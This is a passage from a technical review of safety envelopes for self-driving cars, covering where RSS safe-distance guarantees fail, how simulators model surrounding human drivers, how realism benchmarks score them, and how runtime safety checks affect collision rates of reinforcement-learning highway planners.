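With a starting gap of 1 metre, the ego vehicle would hit the leader after 0.7 seconds, before the ego vehicle had begun to brake. Koopman and colleagues therefore calculate how much the gap shrinks by the time the two speeds match, and use this distance when it is larger than the original figure.

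The RSS theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the leader can brake harder than the ego vehicle has to. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, and Strauss and Mitsch include it among the conditions of their proof. The problem arises when engineers shorten the gap based on what they know about a particular leader. Suppose the car normally allows for leaders that brake at 8 m/s², recognises a lorry with weak brakes, and lowers the value to 4. The gap given by the formula then drops from 30 metres to zero. Keeping the value at 8 would be safe, because a leader that brakes less hard than expected is always further ahead than expected.

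Researchers in Munich had found this kind of collision before Mobileye published RSS. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, used Isabelle, another program for checking proofs, and assumed that the ego vehicle reacts instantly. If it can stop before the leader's present position, there is no collision. If it would stop at or beyond the leader's stopping point, a collision is certain. Between these points, the answer depends on speeds and brakes. When the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and comes to rest sooner, it needs more than

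(*v* − *u*)² / 2(*b* − *B*).

A car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s must start more than 8 metres behind a lorry braking at 4 m/s² from 22 m/s to avoid hitting it, even though the car stops in a shorter distance.

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, added a reaction time. This raised the number of cases from three to five and required a further distinction based on whether the leader stops before the ego vehicle reacts. For the two cars at 30 m/s, the formula gives the same 4 metres. Without the delay, the distance would be zero, because the ego vehicle would fall back as soon as both cars braked. The reaction time therefore accounts for the whole distance, but adding the full 30 metres the car travels during the one-second delay would be far too cautious.

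### Friction, slopes and bends

The following rule takes the ego vehicle's braking rate as given, but the road and the tyres decide whether the car can achieve it. On a downhill slope at an angle *θ*, the hardest possible braking is roughly

*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.5, a car on a flat road can brake at 4.9 m/s², enough for the 4 m/s² in the example values. On a 10% downhill slope with the same surface, it manages only 3.9.

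Bends also use up grip, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. At 30 m/s on a flat bend with a radius of 300 metres, turning takes 3 m/s² of the 4.9 available. The two forces act at right angles, so about 3.9 m/s² is left for braking. Koopman and colleagues add that overheated or wet brakes and worn tyres can reduce braking further.

A slippery road weakens the guarantee most when only one of the cars is on it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s on ice, can brake at no more than 1 m/s², and don't accelerate during a response time of 0.3 seconds. The ego vehicle needs a gap of only 4.5 metres, because the leader can't stop quickly either. If the leader's tyres are on a cleared strip where it can brake at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 103 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe a similar case in snow, where the following car is slightly to one side of the cleared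 tyre tracks. The safe gap depends on the surface under each tyre during the stop, so the road's average friction isn't enough to calculate it.

Conditions can also change after the car has started to brake. In another of their examples, the ego vehicle starts down a steep hill on dry road and meets ice halfway. The leader, which has already slid through the valley and up the far side, slides back into the ego vehicle despite the large initial gap. Engineers also can't rule out a leader that stops faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a boulder that has just fallen onto the road.

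### Sensor errors and missed objects

The formula uses the gap and both speeds, none of which the car can measure exactly. With the example values and both cars at 30 m/s, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated safe distance 3.8 metres too short. Underestimating the ego vehicle's speed by 1 m/s makes it about 8 metres too short. An error in the measured gap changes the apparent safety margin by the same distance.

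Old measurements cause a similar error. Roohi and colleagues point out that the original RSS allows time for the car to respond but assumes that it observes other cars without delay. They argue informally that cars could crash if they used the same formula with delayed values. If the information is 0.2 seconds old, the car needs about 9 metres more space at 30 m/s. Including the sensing delay in the response time would probably fix this for one car following another, but Roohi and colleagues want a formal proof of any repair.

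Sensor noise has no strict upper limit, so engineers can't keep the proof by adding a margin for measurement error. Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad readings is always possible, however unlikely, and that averaging over many readings takes more time than the car has. They also warn against feeding probabilities through the RSS equations, because the result would no longer prove safety.

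A missed object is worse than a badly measured one. If the perception system doesn't detect a lorry ahead, the software has no gap to check and may let the car accelerate into the lorry. Requiring a larger following distance doesn't help, because the software applies it only to vehicles that have been detected.

To guard against missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. Suppose each system misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if just 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray that blinds both systems, joint failures become about 300 times as frequent. The argument therefore depends much more on whether the misses are independent than on how reliable each system is,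 and independence is hard to demonstrate for failures this rare.

### Several vehicles at once

RSS prevents contradictory instructions by checking each neighbour separately, but avoiding the car in front can still mean being hit by the one behind.

When another car cuts in, there may be no braking rate that lets a driverless car avoid both hitting the car ahead and being hit from behind. Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s with another car 10 metres behind it. A third car cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The driverless car responds after 0.3 seconds and has to brake at more than 7.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver would stop in time if the driverless car braked at 4 m/s², but would need a gap of about 43 metres if it braked at 7.2 m/s². Swerving helps only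 if there is free space to the side.

The ego vehicle has not broken the RSS rules here. The car in front cut in recklessly, and the one behind was following too closely. The guarantee does not apply because the cut-in left an unsafe gap from the start. The ego vehicle could still have escaped by braking hard if the car behind had not been there. Losing the guarantee therefore doesn't make a crash certain, but the outcome depends on how much braking capacity and space the ego vehicle has left.

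The rules also have gaps. Hasuo explains that researchers write and prove RSS rules for one type of situation at a time, and that a guarantee for the whole journey would need rules for every situation the car might meet. The intersection study mentioned earlier added a rule for junctions that was safe in experiments without being overly cautious. Where no rule exists, Hasuo suggests leaving the planner in charge. This is sensible, since the checks still protect the car in the situations they cover. But it leaves a learned planner unchecked in the situations that engineers have not analysed, some of which may also have been rare in its training.

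### Traffic rules outside the envelope

A car can keep every safe distance and still break the law, because the distance formulas contain no term for a red light, a speed limit or a ban on overtaking.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues turned parts of the German overtaking law into temporal logic. A driver who moves out must not endanger anyone behind, must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken, and must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible. The team interpreted the first two duties as keeping safe distances, and the third as moving back as soon as the gap to the overtaken vehicle is safe. They then checked a simulated overtaking manoeuvre by an existing controller. The car kept the required safe distances but broke the third rule by staying in the left lane longer than necessary, which a distance envelope alone would not have detected.

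*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to planners based on language models, using reachable sets to check their driving decisions. The check includes formal versions of German traffic rules, because putting the rules in the prompt would leave the model to interpret them. The check covers only the rules that someone has formalised. Some are hard to formalise because they depend on judgement. Even "as soon as possible" needed an interpretation before a computer could test it.

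### Can engineers make the conditions hold more often?

One approach is to agree on what a car may assume about other road users. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers which of their behaviours a safety model should treat as reasonably foreseeable. Hasuo cites it as a notable example of standards work in which people have argued for using RSS. He expects clearer boundaries of responsibility to help manufacturers, who otherwise face unpredictable liability. Agreed assumptions also make guarantees from different companies easier to compare and give courts something to refer to. They help more with assigning blame than with preventing crashes, because they don't stop drivers from behaving in unforeseeable ways.

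Koopman and colleagues want to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, called micro operational design domains, each with its own parameter values. One might cover flat, dry motorway at a steady speed, and another a steep road with patches of ice. Engineers would prove that the car's following distance is safe in the worst case within each set, so the car wouldn't have to allow for ice on a warm summer day. The table gives some of the distances Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. Braking is in multiples of *g*.

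| Leader's hardest braking | Ego vehicle can brake at 0.05–0.1 *g* | 0.3–0.4 *g* | 0.6–1.0 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| Over 1 *g* | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

A single set of parameters for all these conditions would require a following distance of 727 metres everywhere. With separate sets, a car on a good road can follow at 41 metres if the car ahead can't brake harder than 1 *g*.

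The uncertainty then lies in choosing the right set. Koopman and colleagues propose basing the choice on probabilities, using evidence such as the weather, the map and messages from other vehicles. Near freezing, the car would switch to a more cautious set before it reached a bridge, even if it had not detected ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow right down because a child might follow. When conditions fall outside every set, it would switch to a defensive mode and usually stop.

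This keeps the mathematical proof separate from the guess about conditions, and engineers can test each set on a track, but it doesn't make the guess reliable. The car must also switch sets early enough, because each proof assumes that the gap is already safe when the car enters the new conditions. A car following at 41 metres on dry road can't open a gap of 695 metres when it reaches the ice. With the leader still on good grip, a gap of about 40 metres would be safe there only if both cars were travelling at no more than about 6 m/s. The car therefore has to predict the ice some way ahead, and the guarantee still fails on a patch it didn't predict.

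Hasuo points to research on another approach, uncertainty-aware RSS, which aims to make the rules tolerate errors in measured positions and object recognition. He also mentions proposals to use a neural network's confidence scores and to look for disagreements between different kinds of sensor. Comparing sensors could reveal an object that one of them missed, but not one that they all missed.

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff tested their Isabelle checker on 3.9 million observations from 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101. With exact measurements and no reaction time, it classed 99.74% of the observations as safe. To allow for measurement error, they then replaced each measurement with a range of possible values, and the checker approved a gap only if every value in the range was safe. It approved 99.05% of the same observations with a narrow range and 90.92% with a range 16 times as wide.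 A car with this check would therefore have to respond in many situations that were actually safe. Better sensors would allow a narrower range, which would make the check more permissive as well as safer.

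## How do simulators imitate human drivers around the car?

A safety envelope's guarantee depends on what other road users do, and so does the result of a closed-loop test. In a simulator, software moves the neighbouring cars. If they drive more predictably than people do, or cannot react at all, a planner's score may be misleading even if the rest of the simulation is accurate. To control these cars, developers can replay recorded movements, use formulas for following and changing lanes, train a model on recorded traffic, or let simulated drivers learn by trial and error from driving among one another.

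### Replaying the recording

Log replay moves every neighbour exactly as it moved in a recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. The movements are real, so nobody has to model human behaviour, but they only make sense while the ego vehicle drives roughly as the recorded driver did. Log replay is one of two traffic modes in nuPlan, the planning benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*.

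Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with another car 10 metres behind at the same speed. In the recording, the ego vehicle's human driver kept going. The planner instead brakes at 2 m/s², perhaps for a pedestrian who might step out. The replayed car continues at 10 m/s and hits the ego vehicle after 3.2 seconds, although a real driver would have had plenty of time to slow down.

nuPlan does not normally blame the planner when another car runs into it from behind. This helps, but the false collision can still affect the result. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, present a test suite called BehaviorBench that assigns fault in a similar way but ends the drive at any collision. The ego vehicle then never reaches its goal, so the planner scores zero for that scene.

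Log replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human merge, the replayed car slows down at the same moment, and the planner gets the gap without having to negotiate for it.

### Formulas for following and changing lanes

nuPlan's other mode uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Let *v* be a car's speed, *u* the speed of the car in front and *s* the gap between them. The IDM sets the acceleration to

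d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*S*/*s*)²],

where *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v*₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and *S* is the gap the driver wants:

*S* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*(*v* − *u*) / 2√(*ab*).

Here *s*₀ is the smallest gap the driver accepts at a standstill, *T* is the preferred time gap and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. The last term increases the desired gap when the driver is closing in on the car in front.

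Distelzweig and colleagues use values similar to nuPlan's: 15 m/s for *v*₀, 1 metre for *s*₀, 1.5 seconds for *T*, 1 m/s² for *a* and 2 m/s² for *b*. With these values, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind one travelling at 8 m/s, has a desired gap of 1 + 15 + 7.1 = 23.1 metres. Its acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 1.33 = −0.53 m/s², so it brakes gently. On an empty road, it would accelerate at 0.80 m/s².

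If another car cuts in 5 metres ahead at the same speed of 10 m/s, the wanted gap is 16 metres and the formula gives −9.4 m/s², an emergency stop. A human driver would probably have seen the car coming across, eased off earlier and tolerated a short gap for a few seconds. IDM cars in nuPlan cannot do this because they react only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) note in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these cars ignore an attempted lane change, then brake too hard if the other car merges anyway.

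In steady traffic, IDM cars leave a lot of room. At 10 m/s, a car with these values settles 17.9 metres behind its leader, while RSS with the earlier example values requires only 10.9 metres. A planner can therefore find gaps that human drivers might have closed.

The IDM covers only following. For lane changes, simulators often add MOBIL, a rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. A driver may change lanes only if the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a set limit. The change must also be worthwhile:

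*G* + *p*(*N* + *O*) > threshold.

*G* is the change in the driver's own acceleration. *N* and *O* are the changes for the cars behind in the new and old lanes, and the politeness factor *p* sets how much the driver cares about those cars.

The driver braking at 0.53 m/s² behind the slower car could accelerate at 0.80 m/s² in the left lane, which is clear ahead, so *G* is 1.33. If the driver moved over, a car in that lane, also doing 10 m/s, would be 12 metres behind and would go from accelerating at 0.80 m/s² to braking at 0.98 m/s², so *N* is −1.78. Nobody is behind the driver in the old lane. With a politeness of 0.3, the total is 0.80 and the driver moves over if the threshold is lower than that, but with a politeness of 1, the total is −0.45 and the driver stays.

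nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane and do not use MOBIL. None of them will ever change lanes into a short gap in front of the ego vehicle, which is the situation where the RSS guarantee is most likely to fail. A planner with a safety envelope may therefore do well in this traffic without the envelope facing its hardest test.

IDM drivers also make few mistakes. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran eight-second simulations of difficult nuPlan scenes. No IDM cars left the road, and only 0.17% collided with one another. In the recordings, 4.36% left the road and 0.40% collided with one another, though some of those events are probably labelling errors. Collisions with the ego vehicle were more common in IDM traffic than in log replay (2.33% against 1.53%), which Peng and colleagues attribute to the fact that the IDM responds only to the vehicle in front.

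### Traffic learned from recordings

A learned traffic model predicts what a human driver would do next. One widely used model, SMART, works much like a language model. Its vocabulary is a set of typical half-second movements taken from recorded driving, and the version that Hagedorn and colleagues added to nuPlan has 1,024 of them. Every half second, the model uses the map and the last second of traffic to pick the most likely next movement for each vehicle. Unlike nuPlan's IDM cars, SMART cars change lanes, make U-turns, pull over and respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

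Peng and colleagues use a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into plausible trajectories. The model controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories.

Models that imitate human drivers suffer from covariate shift, just as imitation-trained planners do, and even with good models the simulated cars crash. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate on nuPlan of 8.14% for its own model and 23.91% for the next best. A planner tested in such traffic has to deal with crashed and swerving cars far more often than it would on the road.

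Learned drivers may also yield too readily. People usually start to merge only when they expect the other driver to let them in, so recordings contain many merges in which the other driver did. A model may learn that cars yield whenever a neighbour starts to move over. An aggressive planner could then complete merges in simulation that a real driver would have contested. Hagedorn and colleagues found that several planners scored higher on lane changes in light traffic with SMART than with the IDM, and attributed this to more cooperative neighbours. The scores don't measure whether real drivers would have cooperated as much.

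### Drivers that learn from one another

In self-play, one policy controls all the cars in a scene and learns by trial and error. It needs no examples of human driving, though the simulation may start from recorded scenes. Training takes a huge amount of simulated driving. GigaFlow, a well-known self-play system, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training.

The drivers get used to one another's habits, which need not be human ones. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy this way and used it as a planner in 1,000 busy scenes drawn from Waymo's recordings. They then changed only the surrounding traffic:

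| Traffic around the planner | Drives with a collision that was the planner's fault |
|---|---|
| The same self-play policy | 0.5% |
| IDM | 4.0% |
| SMART | 4.6% |
| Log replay | 21.2% |

More training didn't close the gap between self-play and IDM traffic. The log replay figure probably overstates the problem, because hitting a car ahead counts as the planner's fault even if a real driver would have given way. IDM and SMART cars can respond to the planner, so the eightfold to ninefold increase with them is better evidence that the planner had adapted to the cars it trained with.

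GigaFlow varies its simulated drivers by giving each one its own random weights for parts of the reward, such as avoiding collisions or driving comfortably. The network takes these weights as input, so it learns many driving styles, and engineers can select one by setting the weights. Distelzweig and colleagues used this method to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. Their original self-play planner, trained without such variety, caused collisions in 0.9% of drives among aggressive drivers and 5.9% among cautious ones. Cautious traffic was harder for it, perhaps because it had trained among assertive drivers and hadn't learned to handle hesitation.

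### The same planners in different traffic

In the first nuPlan results, a planner based on the IDM scored 0.73 out of 1 in log replay and 0.76 in IDM traffic, ahead of the learned planners in both. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that the IDM traffic result might be unfair, because the planner and the traffic are based on similar assumptions about how vehicles behave.

Later experiments partly support this warning. Hagedorn and colleagues retested 14 planners after replacing the IDM traffic with SMART, and nearly all the scores fell. The IDM planner still scored 77 out of 100 on ordinary scenes, but its score on difficult ones dropped from 62 to 55, one of the larger losses. Sharing the traffic's assumptions can also lower a planner's score. When neither the planner nor the traffic takes adjacent lanes into account, cars merge into one another. In scenes at pick-up and drop-off areas,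 the IDM planner scored 12 points higher with SMART. It also had no clear advantage in IDM traffic in BehaviorBench's busy scenes, where it scored 15.1, compared with 15.7 with SMART and 20.5 in self-play traffic.

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with their diffusion traffic. Both teams used the same set of difficult nuPlan scenes, which makes it possible to compare their results:

| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion |
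|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM planner | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

The IDM scores agree to within a point, so the two set-ups are otherwise similar, but the imitation-trained planners lose points with one learned traffic model and gain up to 13 with the other. Peng and colleagues take the gains as a sign that learned planners interact better than tests with IDM traffic can show.

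The scores for the recorded human suggest another explanation. This "planner" repeats the path a person once drove and can't respond to anything, yet it gains 17 points in diffusion traffic. The neighbours must be accommodating it or staying close to their own recorded movements, and the second seems likely because many are replayed. That would also favour planners trained to drive like the recorded human. The experiment can't separate this effect from better interaction, so the gains are weak evidence that learned planners would do better on real roads.

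Planners may also do worse because the traffic differs from what they met in training. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Planner scores 90 in log replay and 83 in IDM traffic, and attributes the drop to training only with unresponsive traffic. The planner that *CaRL* introduces was trained among IDM cars. When Hagedorn and colleagues tested it on lane changes in very dense traffic, its score fell from 66 with the IDM to 29 with SMART, though this test had only ten scenes.

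### Scoring realism

The best-known test of simulated traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, a model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. If the model is realistic, what actually happened next should be fairly typical of these versions.

The 2025 test measures ten features. Four describe motion, such as speed and turning. Three describe interactions: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running red lights. For each feature, software builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how common the recorded value is. If 20% of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same band as its real speed, the likelihood for speed is 0.2. The final score is a weighted average of the features'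 likelihoods.

Simulated vehicles that hold a constant velocity score 0.3985 on Waymo's test, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). On the 2024 version of the test, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that models drivers with formulas. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) reached 0.7858 with a version of SMART, which ranked first on the leaderboard when they submitted it. *AutoWorld* reached 0.7865 in March 2026 by imitation alone. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.

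A difference of 0.0007 probably means little. Pei and colleagues used the realism score as a training reward, so their result partly reflects how well a model can learn the test. The practical maximum is well below 1. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse submitted 32 copies of the real trajectories, using only scenes without recorded collisions or cars leaving the road, and scored 0.82. Random driving scored 0.454.

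Cornelisse also found that collisions and leaving the road make up half the score in the version she examined, which had nine features. Each counts at most once per simulated future, so adding one collision to each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single future barely changed it. Labelling errors distort the score further. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, mostly because of errors in the data. When Cornelisse removed all these events and left the driving otherwise unchanged, the score was only 0.72, because models score higher when they reproduce the errors.

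A high realism score does not guarantee safe traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), pure self-play scores 0.68, and adding a little human data raises this to 0.725. A SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving scores 0.755 despite colliding more often. Waymo's realism score mainly covers selected vehicles, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts crashes and traffic violations by every moving vehicle.

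The bigger limitation for testing planners is that the self-driving car in the challenge is also supposed to behave as it did in the recording. So the challenge does not test how traffic responds to a planner that brakes earlier than a person would or waits for a much larger gap, as a car with a strict safety envelope might.

### What the main test beds leave out

| Test bed | What moves the other vehicles | Main omissions |
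|---|---|---|
| highway-env | IDM and MOBIL | Real maps, camera and lidar data |
| CARLA | Hand-written rules | Recorded human driving |
| CommonRoad | Hand-made scenes or imported recordings | Camera and lidar data, a large data set of its own |
| nuPlan | Log replay or IDM | Heavy rain, night, pedestrians who react |
| Waymax | Log replay, IDM or the user's own model | Camera images, long drives |

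highway-env is a small open-source simulator in which a planner usually chooses among the same five actions as in the earlier shield example. It is fast and simple enough for training discrete-action planners, but every neighbour follows the same few formulas.

CARLA simulates much more of the car and its surroundings. Delavari and colleagues list cameras, lidar, radar, weather, darkness, suspension and wheel friction, as well as an optional safety module based on RSS. Researchers can use CARLA to study missed objects and slippery roads. Delavari and colleagues also list the limited variety of driving behaviour as an open problem, and Karnchanachari and colleagues consider CARLA's maps and traffic less realistic than those built from real data.

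CommonRoad was the first open-source simulator designed mainly for planning. It comes with a small number of hand-made scenes and tools for importing recordings.

nuPlan has 1,282 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow the recording, even when the cars can react, because their behaviour is hard to model. A pedestrian who would have stopped for the ego vehicle may therefore walk into it. The planner also receives an accurate list of all the objects in the scene, including any that a real car could not see. This leaves out the hidden road users that RSS has special rules for. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested the effect of less accurate positions and sizes by adding random errors to them, and a learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But they didn't remove any objects, so the test doesn't cover missed ones.

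Waymax uses Waymo's recordings and can hide objects that the car's lidar could not have detected. Its scenes last only about nine seconds, compared with 15 in nuPlan, so a bad decision may have no visible consequences before the simulation ends. Neither simulator is fast enough for large-scale self-play. PufferDrive, which Distelzweig and colleagues use, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan, but their version has no traffic lights or stop signs.

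Generative models can now produce the camera images for a test, so researchers can test end-to-end policies in scenes based on real recordings. This makes the scenes look more realistic, but the other vehicles do not necessarily behave more realistically. Peng and colleagues note that Bench2Drive-R, a test bed of this kind, still uses IDM-based models for the other vehicles, so cars that look real may still not respond when the planner tries to change lanes.

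## On simulated highways, do envelopes make discrete-action planners safer?

In ordinary simulated traffic, adding a safety check to a discrete-action planner can prevent more than 90% of its crashes. The benefit is less reliable when neighbouring cars force their way in, and it is hard to detect when the planner drives well without a check.

### Early checks on lane changes

In 2018, Mirchevska and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a formal safety check for lane changes. According to Yan and colleagues, the software tests the actions in descending order of Q-value and executes the first one that keeps a safe distance.

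Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, used a simpler rule on a simulated three-lane motorway. Their planner tracked the six nearest vehicles, which could change lanes at random, and chose among eight actions, including hard braking. The gap to another vehicle had to exceed a fixed minimum distance plus the closing speed multiplied by a minimum time. With invented values of 5 metres and 2 seconds, a car closing at 8 m/s needs 21 metres, and a car matching its leader's speed needs 5. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the RSS example values require about 70 metres, because RSS allows for the leader braking.

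After 3,500 training episodes, the team tested the planner 3,000 times. Even with this check, it still had collisions, and it had more in denser traffic. They then added a network that predicted the next few states during training, and they penalised the policy if any predicted state broke the gap rule. This reduced collisions significantly.

In 2020, Krasowski and colleagues used predicted reachable sets instead of a fixed gap. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a safety layer of this kind, which removes lane changes that would take the car into those sets and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. Reachable sets account for the car ahead braking suddenly, which the gap rule ignores when both cars are travelling at the same speed.

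### The same policy with and without a check

The clearest comparison uses one trained policy twice. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a deep Q-learning planner in highway-env, where the other cars follow the IDM and MOBIL. The results are averages over four traffic settings, from stable to rapidly changing:

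| Road | Collision rate without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 8.55% | 0.51% |
| Merging | 11.19% | 1.20% |
| Junction | 4.50% | 0.73% |
| Racetrack | 8.63% | 0.32% |

The check gives the car a risk budget for the whole drive. Risk depends on how close the nearest vehicle is. The limit for each step is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. A budget of 10 over 100 steps allows 0.1 per step. If the car has used 5 after 20 steps, the limit falls to about 0.06. Dense or quickly changing traffic lowers it further. When the planner's action would exceed the limit, the software uses the action with the lowest predicted risk instead.

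In one of the traffic settings, the car's minimum distance to other vehicles on the motorway was 11.5 metres with the check and 13.9 metres without it, so the check did not simply make the car keep further away from everyone.

Tomashevskiy also derives a limit on how much the check can reduce performance. If the check replaces at most a share *η* of the actions, and each replacement changes the reward by at most *D*, the expected total reward changes by no more than *ηD* / (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With a *γ* of 0.99, replacing 5% of actions and losing up to 0.5 points each time can lower the expected total by at most 2.5 points. It is therefore important to know how often a check intervenes, as well as the collision rate.

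A safety check can prevent fewer crashes when crashes are already rare. Li and colleagues tested merging in highway-env with a 70-metre merging zone, IDM traffic and initial speeds of 17 to 27 m/s. Their planner chose among five actions twice a second. They trained it in medium traffic and ran 400 test episodes at each of three traffic densities. The collision counts below are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

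| Planner | Collisions in 1,200 episodes | Average risk cost, dense traffic | Average time to merge, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9 | 0.44 | 11.6 s |
| With a cost limit in training | 5 | 0.23 | 12.1 s |
| With the cost limit and a check | 8 | 0.02 | 12.3 s |
| The same, learning from several steps at once | 5 | 0.02 | 11.9 s |

Adding the check reduced the risk cost by more than 90% but did not reduce collisions, which rose from five to eight, a change that could easily be chance. The risk cost also counts predicted collisions, which the check is designed to prevent, so some of the reduction is expected. A planner trained with another learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), had about 11 collisions with neither a cost limit nor a check, and its risk cost was as low as that of the checked planners.

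Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, found something similar for a car joining a platoon, a group of connected cars driving close together. They used a two-lane highway in SUMO, with human-driven vehicles in the outer lane and platoons in the inner one. Every half second, the planner either changed lanes or chose one of five accelerations. When trained with penalties for risky behaviour, the PPO planner joined the platoon in about 98% of attempts and collided in fewer than 1%. A separate safety controller based on time to collision prevented crashes effectively, but its interventions could make joining less efficient, since a car that refuses every doubtful gap may miss the platoon.

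### Eleven networks and a safe distance

Yan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in CARLA in June 2026. Their planner has four actions: faster, slower, keep and change lane. A separate rule picks the lane to move into. The planner uses up to 11 Q-networks. One can choose any action, four each lack one action, and six each lack two.

The network with all four actions chooses first. If the safe-distance table rejects its choice, the software uses a network that lacks the rejected action. If that network's choice is also rejected, a network with only the two remaining actions decides. For example, if the first network chooses to go faster but the gap ahead is too short, the next network chooses among slower, keep and change lane. The older method would instead take the action with the second-highest Q-value from the original network, which may have had little training on the alternatives.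 In the newer method, each network learns from the situations in which the software used its choice.

The reward depends on a state machine with four states: keeping lane safely, keeping lane unsafely, changing lanes safely and changing lanes unsafely. The reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed in the safe states and zero in the unsafe ones.

Further rules cover cars between two lanes. A neighbour close to the dividing line counts as being in both lanes, so the ego vehicle can respond before the neighbour has finished moving over. If the ego vehicle is between lanes, it compares the gaps behind it in each lane. When both gaps are too short, it takes the lane where the vehicle behind is further away.

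The tests covered two-lane driving, merging and leaving the motorway, with a mix of aggressive, normal and cautious neighbouring drivers. Each episode lasted up to 40 seconds. Yan and colleagues ran 100 episodes at each traffic density on the two-lane road, and 1,000 episodes per method for merging and exiting. In a second set of tests, neighbouring drivers could force a lane change when the ego vehicle came near, with a probability of one in nine for aggressive drivers, one in 27 for cautious drivers and zero for normal ones.

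The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, calculated from the published collision-free rates. The "Q-order check" is the method from 2018, and the next column adds the rules for cars between lanes, along with other changes that adapt the planner to different roads.

| Test | No check | Q-order check | Q-order check with lane rules | Lagrangian method | IDM takeover | 11 networks |
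|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 91.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Merging | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 0 |
| Exiting | 37.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 60.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 95.0 | 62.0 | 12.5 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 7.1 |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 38.0 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 51.3 | 14.7 | 4.6 |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 72.5 | 33.4 | 14.2 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 7.3 |

In ordinary traffic, even the oldest check prevented nearly all collisions. The 11 networks completed the task more often, taking the exit in 80.2% of episodes, compared with 42.3% for the Q-order check and 50.2% for that check with the lane rules. The planner with the Lagrangian method never took it.

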